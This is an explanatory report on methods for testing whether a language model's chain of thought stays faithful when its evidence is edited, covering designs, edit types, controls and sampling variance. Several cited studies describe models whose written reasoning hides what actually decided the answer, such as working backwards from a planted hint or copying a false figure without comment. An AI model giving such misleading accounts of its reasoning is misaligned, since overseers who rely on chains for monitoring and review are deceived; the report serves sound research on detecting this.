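# Testing whether a language model's chain of thought stays faithful when its evidence is changed

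## What the test measures

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a large language model writes before its final answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which that text reflects the process that produced the answer. In one family of faithfulness tests, a researcher gives a model a question and some evidence, such as a paragraph from an encyclopedia, and stores the chain that the model writes. The researcher then changes the evidence but keeps the question, collects new chains and compares them with the original. Researchers often summarize the comparison as a consistency score, which is the share of new chains that count as matching the original. A faithful chain should usually change when the change in evidence bears on the answer, so a high score is easy to misread as a sign of faithfulness.

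### From question to chain to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. Telling the model to "think step by step" often makes it write out intermediate steps before its answer. Newer reasoning models do this without the instruction, because their training rewarded it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from the Pythagorean theorem, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm.

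Write *z* for the prompt (the question and any evidence), *x* for the chain and *y* for the answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, split the process into two factors:

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) × p(y | z, x)

The first factor is a probability distribution over chains, so the same prompt can yield different chains on different runs. The second factor is the probability of the answer given both the chain and the prompt, since the prompt is still in context when the model answers. The formula does not require the model to use *x*. As Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the chain does not necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first.

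People still read chains as explanations, because worked steps look like the reasons for a result. Safety monitoring, auditing and human review of AI decisions all depend on that reading, according to Jeripity Venkata (2026) in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* To estimate how common this reliance is, Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, and in 14 of the 35 medical ones, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. These figures are estimates because a language model did the classifying, but even a much lower figure would mean that a good deal of research relies on an untested assumption.

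### Faithfulness and its neighbours

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation is an approximation and a critic can always find an input where it differs from what the model did.

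Barez and colleagues break the definition into four requirements:

- Causal relevance: the steps matter. If someone can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step was idle.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the stated steps and not on some other factor.
- Completeness: the chain discloses every critical factor, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the steps meet ordinary standards of reasoning.

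Soundness is an awkward fit among the four conditions because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning faithfully. Barez and colleagues concede this, yet they still list all four as jointly necessary. The other three matter more for this test. Suppose the triangle prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from, so the chain omits what decided the answer.

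Some definitions are stricter. Wang and colleagues call the process faithful only if the prompt influences the answer solely through the chain, so that p(y | z, x) = p(y | x). Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, similarly require three properties. The chain should be sufficient (it largely determines the answer), complete (once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer) and necessary (disturbing the chain changes the answer). Necessity is the one property that nobody can establish by reading transcripts, because testing it requires altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

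Four other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness.

Whether an answer is correct does not show whether the chain of thought is faithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly works out the hypotenuse as 16 cm, then uses 13 cm instead without comment and reaches the right perimeter, even though its written steps do not lead there. A model can also misread its evidence, record the misreading in its chain and give a wrong answer that follows from it. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want answer keys kept out of faithfulness evaluation.

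**Plausibility** is how convincing the chain is to a human reader. Barez and colleagues retell a case in which a trigonometry prompt included the hint "the answer is 4", and the model wrote a derivation ending in 4. An analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. A reader who judged the derivation only by how convincing it looked would not have learned this.

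**Evidence-following** means giving the answer that the supplied evidence supports, even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Suppose a passage says a bridge opened in 1932, and a researcher changes the date to 1951. A model that answers 1951 has followed the evidence, even if its chain falsely attributes the date to general knowledge. A model that answers 1932 has not followed the evidence, but its chain may still be faithful if it notes the passage's date and says the model relied on the one learned in training. The terms are easy to confuse because "faithfulness" in hallucination research often means agreement with the user's input. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, warn that researchers mix up the two senses.

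Similarity of wording does not reliably show whether two chains of thought describe the same process. "The passage gives 1932, so the bridge opened in 1932" and "The passage gives 1951, so the bridge opened in 1951" differ only in the year, yet each may faithfully record a different process. Two chains written from the same passage can also describe the same steps in mostly different words.

### Three routes to an answer

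Suppose the model answers 1932 to the bridge question. It may have copied the year from the passage into the chain and from the chain into the answer. It may have written the chain but taken the year directly from the passage, which was still in the prompt. Or it may have used a year learned in training, without relying on the passage or the chain. Jia and colleagues draw two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain and one bypassing it. Knowledge from training is a third source. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, so a researcher cannot remove it by editing the prompt. It can also enter the chain, where a date learned in training looks exactly like one copied from the passage. A model can also combine these routes, using all three at once.

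With the original passage, the model would answer 1932 whether it used its memory or the passage, so the answer doesn't show which it used. Researchers therefore change the year in the passage to 1951, so that a model using the passage would answer 1951 and one using memory would still answer 1932. An answer of 1951 doesn't show whether the model used its chain of thought or took the year directly from the passage. To test that, the researcher needs a chain and a passage with different years.

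### Three ways to run the experiment

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for this work, one by changing the prompt and the other by changing the chain of thought. In the first, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted biases in multiple-choice prompts. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A); in another, the user suggested an answer. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often chose the answer the bias favored, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the chains justified the biased answers and never mentioned the reordered options. Researchers disagree about whether such an omission proves a chain unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that it may only show that the chain is incomplete.

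Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the chain of thought. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with dots, and then looked at the answers. When they truncated chains from a 175-billion-parameter model, they found that the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. They acknowledged that the method was limited because they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning and compare the chain with it.

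Studies that change a model's evidence use three designs. In this section, E₀ is the original evidence and E₁ is the altered version, while r₀ and r₁ are the chains of thought the model writes from them.

**One test changes the evidence and lets the model reason again.** The model receives E₁, writes a fresh chain r₁ and answers. Jeripity Venkata uses a version of this with 200 factual questions. In one, the model has answered that Gus Trikonis directed a certain film. A follow-up message then cites a false document naming David Nutter and asks the model to think step by step. Another condition supplies the same document but instructs the model to answer from its own knowledge, so that the two chains can be compared. Because both the chain and the answer can change, the test measures the model's whole response to the new evidence. It cannot show on its own that the change in the chain caused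 the change in the answer, since the new evidence may have affected each separately.

**One test changes the evidence but keeps the old chain.** The model answers from one version of the evidence with a chain written from the other, called a stale chain. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) edited a passage to change the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon and had a model write a chain from the edited text. They then restored the original passage, kept the chain and asked for an answer. The passage and the chain supported different answers, so the model's answer showed which one it followed. The same conflict can arise in practice when a system reasons over some documents, receives newer ones and still has its earlier notes in its context when it answers.

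Some tests keep the evidence fixed and change the chain of thought, as Lanham and colleagues did. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts plausible but flawed reasoning at the start of the model's reasoning and lets the model continue. It counts only the cases where the inserted reasoning argues for a different answer from the model's original one. If the insertion supported the original answer, an unchanged answer could mean that the model had either followed the insertion or ignored it. This report uses the design as a comparison because it tests the link from chain to answer and leaves the evidence unchanged.

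Keeping a stale chain is closely related to changing the chain, because the pair (E₁, r₀), the new evidence with the old chain, differs from the original run only in its evidence and from the run where the model reasoned again only in its chain. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) test both kinds of change. They turn the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" into one about Neptune and write a chain for each. Answering the Neptune question with the Vulcan chain measures the question's direct effect on the answer. The reverse swap, which pairs the Vulcan question with the Neptune chain, measures the indirect effect through the reasoning.

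Researchers disagree about how to score a model that changes its answer to match new evidence while its chain of thought stays fixed. Wang and colleagues take the change as a sign that the model bypassed the chain, and so of lower faithfulness. Li and colleagues call it a correction. They score the same behaviour in opposite ways because Wang and colleagues test whether the chain accounts for the answer, while Li and colleagues test whether the answer responds to the evidence. Someone whose documents have just been updated will usually want the answer to change, but the old chain should then no longer be read as its explanation.

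### Three meanings of "consistent"

The claim that a model's reasoning "stays consistent" can mean that the chain keeps its wording, that it still fits the evidence, or that it still matches the answer. With unaltered evidence and a competent model the three tend to go together. An edit pulls them apart. Take the bridge again, with an original chain that reads "The passage gives 1932, so the bridge opened in 1932", and change the passage to 1951. Four outcomes are possible even if the model varies nothing but the year:

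| Year in the regenerated chain | Answer | Keeps the wording? | Fits the altered evidence? | Matches the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1932 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1951 | 1951 | All but the year | Yes | Yes |
| 1951 | 1932 | All but the year | Yes | No |
| 1932 | 1951 | Yes | No | No |

The two chains that keep every word are the two that misreport the passage. A measure of text similarity would rank them highest, and might hardly separate them from the others, since the year is a small part of the sentence. Even the 1951 chain with the 1951 answer is not proof of faithfulness, because the model could have taken the year straight from the passage. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the general point that an answer can agree with the reasoning before it and still come from a shortcut. Han and colleagues accordingly require two things, agreement between chain and answer and evidence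 that the chain had an influence. (Several tests of faithfulness are at bottom tests of self-consistency, on the view of *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for that property.)

Part of the appeal of a consistency score comes from an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the earlier literature: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. This favours a stable chain only when the answer is stable too. Changing one year leaves the input almost the same but makes the evidence support a different answer. If the model gives that answer, its explanation should also change under this assumption. If the edit had changed the colour of the bridge instead, the explanation should have stayed much the same. A score of 90% could therefore be reassuring after the colour change and worrying after the year change.

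## Changing the evidence

Editing the evidence tests a chain of thought only if the tester knows what effect the edit should have. The new year for the bridge was a relevant edit, which should change the reasoning or the answer, while the new colour was an irrelevant one, which should change neither. Researchers make these edits by swapping a name throughout a passage, removing, replacing or duplicating whole passages, or rewriting one decisive fact. Each method also changes something besides the fact it targets, and that side effect can alter the chain of thought too.

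### A running example

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment that anyone ran. A model gets the question "In which country was the author of Pippi Longstocking born?" and two passages:

- Passage A: "Pippi Longstocking is a children's novel by Astrid Lindgren. It came out in 1945."
- Passage B: "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden in 1907."

The original chain might read: "Passage A gives Astrid Lindgren as the author. Passage B gives Sweden as her country of birth. So the answer is Sweden." Researchers call such a question multi-hop because answering it requires combining facts from more than one passage.

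The relevant edit changes "Sweden" to "Norway" in passage B. The irrelevant edit changes the year of publication in passage A from 1945 to 1947. Each edit replaces one word or number, so the amount of editing can't explain why the chain changes much more after one than after the other. The new year also has to be plausible. If passage A dated the novel to 1897, ten years before its author's birth, much of the chain might be about the contradiction, and the edit would no longer be irrelevant.

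### Swapping a name throughout a passage

Entity substitution is the most popular way to make a passage contradict what a model remembers, according to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024). *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes software that does this for questions whose answer is a named person, place, organization, date or number. The software replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with a different answer. For example, it changes "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917.

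The replacement can be another name of the same type, a more famous or less famous name, or a name of the wrong type, such as "the United Nations" instead of "Saint Peter" as the guardian of the gates of heaven. It can also be an alias, such as "Simon Peter", which leaves the facts unchanged.

To separate reading from remembering, Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. They then computed a memorization ratio:

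M = p_old / (p_old + p_new)

Here p_old is the share of altered passages on which the model still gives the old answer, and p_new is the share on which it gives the new one. A model that gives the old answer 20% of the time and the new one 60% of the time has a ratio of 0.25. The ratio excludes the other 20%, where the model gives a third answer, so a model can have a low ratio even if it often fails to give the new answer. Models trained on one large set of search questions rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. These were small question-answering models that wrote no reasoning, so their rates are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

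Substitution leaves the length and layout of a passage almost intact, so it is a good way to test whether an answer came from the passage or from remembered knowledge. Its weakness is that the software replaces strings without regard to their meaning. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, used it to make 99,094 training examples. In one, the birthplace of the actor David Soul changes from Chicago to Amritsar, which produces "Amritsar, Illinois" and "the Amritsar White Sox". In another, the new answer is Sri Lanka, but the excerpt they print still gives the Maldives. Ju and colleagues found no failures in an audit of 200 examples, but those came from the other of their two source datasets. Their automatic checks confirm only that the new name is present, the old one is gone, and the passage has changed without growing or shrinking much. They acknowledge that these checks don't test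 whether the text makes sense.

A model that reads about Amritsar, Illinois, may well comment on the mismatch. The regenerated chain then differs from the original because the edit was clumsy, and a similarity measure cannot distinguish that from a response to the new fact. Longer passages about Lindgren would have the same problem. An encyclopedia entry calls her a Swedish writer and names her home town, Vimmerby, so changing only the word "Sweden" to "Norway" would leave a Swedish writer from Vimmerby, Norway.

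A tester can also have a language model write a new passage instead of editing words in the original. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) used ChatGPT to make up supporting evidence for a false answer, and reported that the result was more coherent than word-level edits. But because every sentence is new, a tester can no longer trace a change in the chain of thought to one fact.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

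Other edits act on whole passages. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, wanted to know what a single passage contributes when a system searches a collection and puts the results in the model's prompt. They used three operators:

- **Remove** deletes the passage, to test whether the model needed it.
- **Replace** swaps it for a passage on a related topic that does not support the answer, to test whether plausible but useless text leads the model astray.
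- **Duplicate** adds a second copy, to test whether repetition has an effect when it brings no new information.

Jain and Vedam tested Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, and GPT-5.2 on multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They ran both models at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable next token. A keyword search supplied five passages for each question. The model returned an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, a list of the passages it had relied on and a one-sentence reason. Jain and Vedam then picked a target passage, preferably one that the model had listed and the dataset marks as supporting, and ran the model again after each edit.

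They measured how far a run had moved with a weighted sum:

D = 0.5 × (1 − |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|) + 0.3 × [answer changed] + 0.2 × |c − c′|

E and E′ are the sets of passages the model listed before and after the edit, and c and c′ are its confidences. The bracket is 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise. In one example, the model was asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. It correctly answered 9,984 with a confidence of 0.9. Without the passage on the county, it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The reported divergence of 0.98 matches the formula's result when the two lists share no passages (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.18).

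The table gives the share of correct answers, followed by the mean divergence from the original run.

| Edit | HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B (200 questions) | 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B (100) | HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 / 0 | 0.540 / 0 | 0.690 / 0 |
| Remove | 0.285 / 0.632 | 0.390 / 0.594 | 0.480 / 0.525 |
| Replace | 0.270 / 0.637 | 0.370 / 0.622 | 0.490 / 0.552 |
| Duplicate | 0.585 / 0.074 | 0.510 / 0.063 | 0.670 / 0.077 |

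Removing passages and replacing them did about equal damage. The kind of replacement also made little difference. In a separate run on about 99 questions, the share of correct answers was 35.4% whether the new passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the passage it replaced. Qwen-3 8B got 58% of the HotpotQA questions right with passages and 22% with none, so the passages clearly helped, but the model could answer about a fifth of the questions without them.

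Some of the divergence after a removal comes from the formula itself, because a model cannot list a passage that is no longer there. If it listed two passages at first and only the remaining one afterwards, the evidence term contributes 0.25 even if the answer and the confidence stay the same.

Duplication left the number of correct HotpotQA answers from Qwen-3 8B unchanged, which makes it the more interesting case. Jain and Vedam conclude that a duplicate is not fully neutral because the divergence of 0.074 differs significantly from zero. This is weak evidence, since the measure cannot be negative and any fluctuation makes its average positive. Their test of the copy's position is more informative. On 60 questions, the divergence was 0.086 with the copy before all the passages and 0.045 with it at the end, which suggests that position has some effect of its own.

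Jain and Vedam also removed two supporting passages at once, in 51 HotpotQA questions where the search had found both. F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, fell by 0.493 on average, compared with 0.205 and 0.186 when they removed only one passage or the other. They take this to mean that passages can matter jointly in ways that single removals miss, but the averages overstate the effect. Compared question by question with the worse of the two single removals, the joint removal lowered F1 by only 0.046 more, so in most questions losing the more important passage hurt the answer nearly as much as losing both. In seven questions (13.7%), the model could do without either passage but not both, so a tester who removed one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. One of these questions asked for a book series that two articles each identified,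 and the model named the wrong series only after losing both.

Deleting a passage also misleads in studies of the chain of thought. Without passage B, the Lindgren prompt doesn't contain the country of birth needed to answer the question. The model may write that the evidence is missing, or it may answer Sweden from memory. Either chain will differ from the original, and neither is clearly the right response. Jain and Vedam concede that their edits also change the length of the prompt and how the model spreads its attention over it, so they refer to sensitivity to an edit rather than a passage's causal role. Replacing the passage fills the gap but introduces new names that may appear in the chain.

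CUE-R also compares logged evidence use rather than reasoning text, and its formula leaves out the one-sentence reason. The list of passages is the model's own report of what it relied on, so it could be as unfaithful as any chain of thought.

### Editing one decisive fact

A narrower edit leaves every passage in place and changes only the fact that decides the answer. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with criminal cases in *JPO*. The JPO method trains a model to predict the applicable article of Chinese criminal law, the charge and the length of the sentence. The model first learns to imitate four-step rationales written by a larger model, and then gets rewards for correct predictions and for steps that fit together.

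To test whether the reasoning was connected to the predictions, collaborators with legal backgrounds edited one fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the grade of an injury, the quantity of a drug or the amount of money involved. Under Article 234, for example, intentional injury carries up to three years in prison, but three to ten years if the injury is serious. Raising the grade to serious in the forensic report should therefore lengthen the sentence. Kang and colleagues counted how often the cited article, the charge or the sentence changed in the direction the law requires. The rate was 0.43 for the base model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), 0.61 after imitation alone and 0.83 after the full method. The fully trained model reached only 0.60 when the larger model that wrote the rationales could start from the verdict and work backwards to justify it.

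They call this a "counterfactual consistency rate". It rewards outputs that change, so it runs in the opposite direction from a consistency score.

The experiment's strength is that people who know the law chose the edits. Deciding which fact ought to change a sentence takes expertise that a program swapping names does not have. But Kang and colleagues also read the result as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. That does not follow, because the model could have taken the new injury grade straight from the case description. The rate measures how often the prediction follows the evidence. Kang and colleagues also describe no matching set of irrelevant edits. A predicted sentence that fluctuates at random will move the expected way some of the time, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.43, or of the 0.83, is due to chance.

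### Checks on an edit

Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, made one-fact edits to train models and not to test them, but their rules for accepting an edit suit a test equally well. Their illustration is close to the Lindgren one: a book's author, Ada, is born in Berlin instead of Paris, and the answer changes from France to Germany. An edit passes only if it meets these conditions:

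- The altered context supports the new answer and no other.
- It no longer supports the old answer.
- The original context does not support the new answer.
- The edit changes a single claim, updates every repetition of that claim and leaves the other passages exactly as they were.

Many questions cannot meet them. Chu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write and check the edits, and 71.0% of 7,276 questions yielded a valid one. The share was 88% for 2WikiMultihopQA but only 60% for MuSiQue, another multi-hop collection. People who then audited a sample of 300 accepted about 97.5% of the edits, after weighting for the size of each dataset. A tester who applies the rules strictly should therefore expect to throw away a good part of the material and to trust most of what is left. (Li and colleagues use a lighter check, in which one model proposes a replacement of the same type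 and then answers from each version of the passages alone.)

Traces of the old fact are harder to remove when there is more evidence. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), the correct answer appeared on average in 16.7 of the 100 passages that a search returned for one set of questions, and in 21.5 for another. The researchers deliberately edited only some of these passages, and the models switched answers much more often when the edited passages were the top-ranked ones. An experimenter who leaves traces of the old fact by accident gives the model contradictory evidence, and keeping the old answer may then be the better reading of it.

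Judging whether an edited passage reads naturally requires a human reader, ideally one who does not know what was edited. Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind themselves. They found the text grammatical in 84% of ordinary same-type swaps and 98% of unedited passages, and they could identify the intended answer in 82% of the swaps and 91% of the originals. Some questions are faulty before any editing, so the originals are worth grading too.

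### Controls

Even a valid relevant edit has to be compared with two other edits. The irrelevant edit changes a fact that has no bearing on the answer, and a paraphrase changes the wording but not the facts. For example, passage B might become "Sweden was the birthplace, in 1907, of Astrid Lindgren." If chains change as much after these edits as after the change to Norway, the test has measured sensitivity to editing rather than use of the evidence.

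Harmless edits can affect results more than one would expect. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a name with an alias, their model gave neither name at least 15% of the time. Strict marking explains part of this, because many of the answers they inspected were other forms of the original name.

Adding irrelevant text can greatly change a model's answers. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. In one condition, they put about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between the statement and the question. With this filler, Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. In other model families, the same filler lowered the rate by as much as 38.8 percentage points. Adding a paragraph of harmless background is therefore not a fair control for changing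 one word, and an irrelevant edit should match the relevant one in length and, as far as possible, in position.

### Writing down the expected change

Before sampling any chains, the tester should write down which step ought to change, what it should change to, and which steps ought to stay the same. Otherwise, any difference can be mistaken for a response to the edit, and someone who has already read the chains will usually find one that fits.

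Chu and colleagues build this into their procedure. They identify the first step whose support the edit removes. Every earlier step must hold under both versions of the evidence, and at the affected step each version of the statement must have support in its own context and not in the other. For the Lindgren question the predictions might look like this:

| Edit | Author in the chain | Birthplace in the chain | Answer |
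|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lindgren | Sweden | Sweden |
| Sweden becomes Norway in B | Lindgren | Norway | Norway |
| 1945 becomes 1947 in A | Lindgren | Sweden | Sweden |
| Paraphrase of B | Lindgren | Sweden | Sweden |
| Second copy of B | Lindgren | Sweden | Sweden |
| B removed | Lindgren | Nothing in the passages | No answer, or Sweden from memory |

Suppose a regenerated chain concludes that passage B must be about a different Lindgren, attributes the novel to her and ends with the answer Norway. This is the expected answer, but the chain changed at the author step, which the edit gave no reason to change. A tester who checked only a similarity value or only the answer would count this as a success.

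Naming the claim that should change is safer than naming its place in the chain, because a freely sampled chain may begin with the birthplace or put both facts in one sentence. Chu and colleagues can refer to the first affected step because their procedure constructs both chains.

### Famous, obscure and invented facts

The same edit tests different things depending on what the model learned in training. Lindgren's nationality is well known, so changing it to Norwegian makes the passage contradict a strong memory. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models and found that 17 relied more on memory for countries that people write about often. The largest, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern, perhaps because it was trained on enough text to store the rare facts as well.

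A famous fact is therefore a demanding test of whether evidence can override memory, but the results are also the hardest to interpret. Because the altered passage is false, a model that sticks to Sweden and explains why may be behaving sensibly. Even a model that accepts Norway may first comment on the conflict, which makes its chain longer and less like the original.

Obscure facts reduce the conflict with the model's memory, but the tester has to find out whether the model knows them. Small models in the same study almost never gave the remembered answer when asked who wrote a book. But the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models named none of these authors correctly even when nothing in the prompt contradicted the right answer. They didn't know the authors, so their results are not evidence of careful reading. The tester can first ask each question without the passages, then analyse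 the known and unknown facts separately. One run may not be enough, because changing only the phrasing of the question shifted reliance on memory by tens of percentage points.

A model cannot recall invented facts from its training. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) replaced each intermediate and final answer in a multi-hop question with a fictional one and had a language model rewrite the passages to fit. When they asked the questions without the passages, both models they tested scored zero. This is a useful check, but it covers only the final answer. The questions keep their real subjects, so a model asked about Pippi Longstocking could still write the name of the real author, Astrid Lindgren, into its chain of thought from memory.

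Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy fell from 59.08% to 50.86% on the passages rewritten with invented facts. The model may have been relying on memory on the originals, or it may find reasoning harder when every name is unfamiliar. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out that a test with invented facts alone cannot separate these explanations. They built two sets of documents with the same facts and sentence structure, one with real names and one with invented names. Toronto, for example, becomes Metrovale throughout, and its university becomes the University of Metrovale. They call the difference in a model's performance between the two sets its "knowledge advantage gap". The gap shrank but did not close when the model could consult the documents.

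The same pairing would work for testing chains of thought. The tester would write passages about an invented novelist, matching the structure of the Lindgren passages, and change her country of birth in the same way. If the birthplace step changes as predicted for the invented novelist but not for Lindgren, the model is probably relying on its memory of Lindgren.

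## Sampling enough chains

The same prompt can yield different chains, so a tester who collects one chain before an edit and one after it can't tell whether the edit caused the difference. In the Lindgren example, the chain might start with the author before the irrelevant change of year and with the birthplace after it, but the model may vary that order even without an edit.

A model's final answer can also vary between runs on the same question. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) includes a check that sampled three chains per question, at a temperature of 0.6, for 60 questions in each of two set-ups. (Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens.) A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer all three times on 93% of its logic questions. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 75% of its mathematics problems, so on the other 25%, two single runs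 could have given different answers even though nothing had changed.

### Baseline similarity

Baseline similarity is how similar repeated chains are to one another when the evidence is unchanged. Without it, the similarity measured after an edit has no reference point.

Researchers often compute similarity from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The cosine of the angle between two lists is close to 1 when the texts are alike. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) removed single sentences from a model's chains, had the model continue from the same point, and compared each removed sentence with its replacement. The median similarity was 0.8. A tester who required 0.8 for a match would have rejected about half of those replacements, even though the prompt was the same. This baseline will differ for whole chains, other subjects and other embedding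 models, so each test has to measure its own.

For each question, the tester samples one set of chains from the original context, one from the relevant edit and one from the irrelevant edit. Suppose each set has 20 chains (these counts are invented). Of the 20 new chains from the unaltered Lindgren passages, 18 match the original chain. After the relevant edit, which changes Sweden to Norway, 17 match. After the irrelevant edit, which changes 1945 to 1947, 18 match. The 85% consistency score after the relevant edit is weak evidence of how the model treats the change, because the model scores only 90% with no edit.

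The original chain is also only one sample. If it is unusual, few chains will match it in any of the three sets. The tester can reduce this risk by comparing all the chains from the original context with one another. Twenty chains give 190 pairs, but because the pairs share chains, they carry much less information than 190 independent pairs.

Everything except the edited fact has to stay the same, including the model version, instructions, passage order, sampling settings and length limit. It also helps to alternate between the three contexts instead of finishing one before starting the next, in case a provider updates the model halfway through.

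The length limit can bias the results. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), about 45% of chains hit the limit before they finished, both at a temperature of 0.1 and at 0.7. Of the roughly 225 problems with unfinished chains, 195 had them at both temperatures. Discarding unfinished chains would therefore remove particular questions from a test rather than a random share of its chains.

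### Why temperature zero hides variation

Many studies generate their chains at temperature 0, including Jain and Vedam's and a faithfulness test from September 2026, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. This makes results easier to reproduce and requires only one run per prompt. But the tester sees only one chain from the distribution and can't tell how probable the alternatives were. Suppose that, at an ordinary temperature, a model takes Lindgren's birthplace from the altered passage 55% of the time and from memory 45% of the time. At temperature 0, the model may use the passage every time, which would make its reliance on the evidence look perfectly stable.

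Temperature 0 can also make an irrelevant edit look important. When two continuations are almost equally probable, changing one digit elsewhere in the prompt can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the chain may then differ too. A tester who samples one chain per context would see a large change in such a case, but sampling 20 chains per context at an ordinary temperature may show nearly the same mixture before and after the edit.

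Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. Temperature 0 rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which raises that variance to 1/4, and sampling more answers can't reduce it. If the probabilities run from 1/3 to 1 instead, temperature 0 also shifts the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. The rise in variance between questions is consistent with measurements by Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On a set of code-reasoning questions, the total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 more of it came from differences between questions.

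Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical text either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the output of commercial model services still varies at that setting. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B and got 80 different texts, which first diverged around token 103. The way a server groups its arithmetic depends on how many requests it is handling at once, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change which token scores highest. With software that fixed the grouping, all 1,000 texts were identical.

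A tester should normally use the temperature at which people will run the model, because the test is meant to describe how the model behaves in use.

### Which text to collect

A model's "reasoning" can mean the raw chain, a summary of that chain, or the explanation in the reply to the user. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes services that return the raw chain, services that return only a model-written summary, and settings that return no reasoning text.

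A summary adds a source of variation, because the summarizing model may leave out the one step that changed or word an unchanged step differently each time. The tester then measures the summarizer along with the model. The explanation in the reply is another kind of text, which the model writes for a reader. The one-sentence reason that Jain and Vedam collected is an explanation of this kind. All three sets of chains should consist of the same kind of text, and the tester should report which kind it is.

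Being able to read the raw chain does not establish that it is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat a chain's visibility and its faithfulness as separate properties that each need their own evidence.

### More questions or more chains

Let *x*ᵢ be the probability that a regenerated chain for question *i* matches the original chain. It might be 0.95 for one question and 0.3 for another. With *Q* questions and *n* chains for each, the variance of the average score is

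Var(score) = σ_b² / Q + σ_w² / (Q × n)

Here σ_b² is the variance of *x*ᵢ between questions, and σ_w² is the average variance between chains for the same question. The formula describes how much the score would vary if someone repeated the test with new questions of the same kind and new chains. Miller gives the same formula in other symbols.

Sampling more chains per question reduces only the within-question part of the variance. Miller works this out for probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, where σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. Compared with one sample per question, two samples cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. By the same formula, doubling the chains from 10 to 20 reduces the variance by only about 8%.

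If the budget is 1,000 regenerated chains, the same assumptions give these standard errors:

| Questions | Chains per question | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 4.3 |
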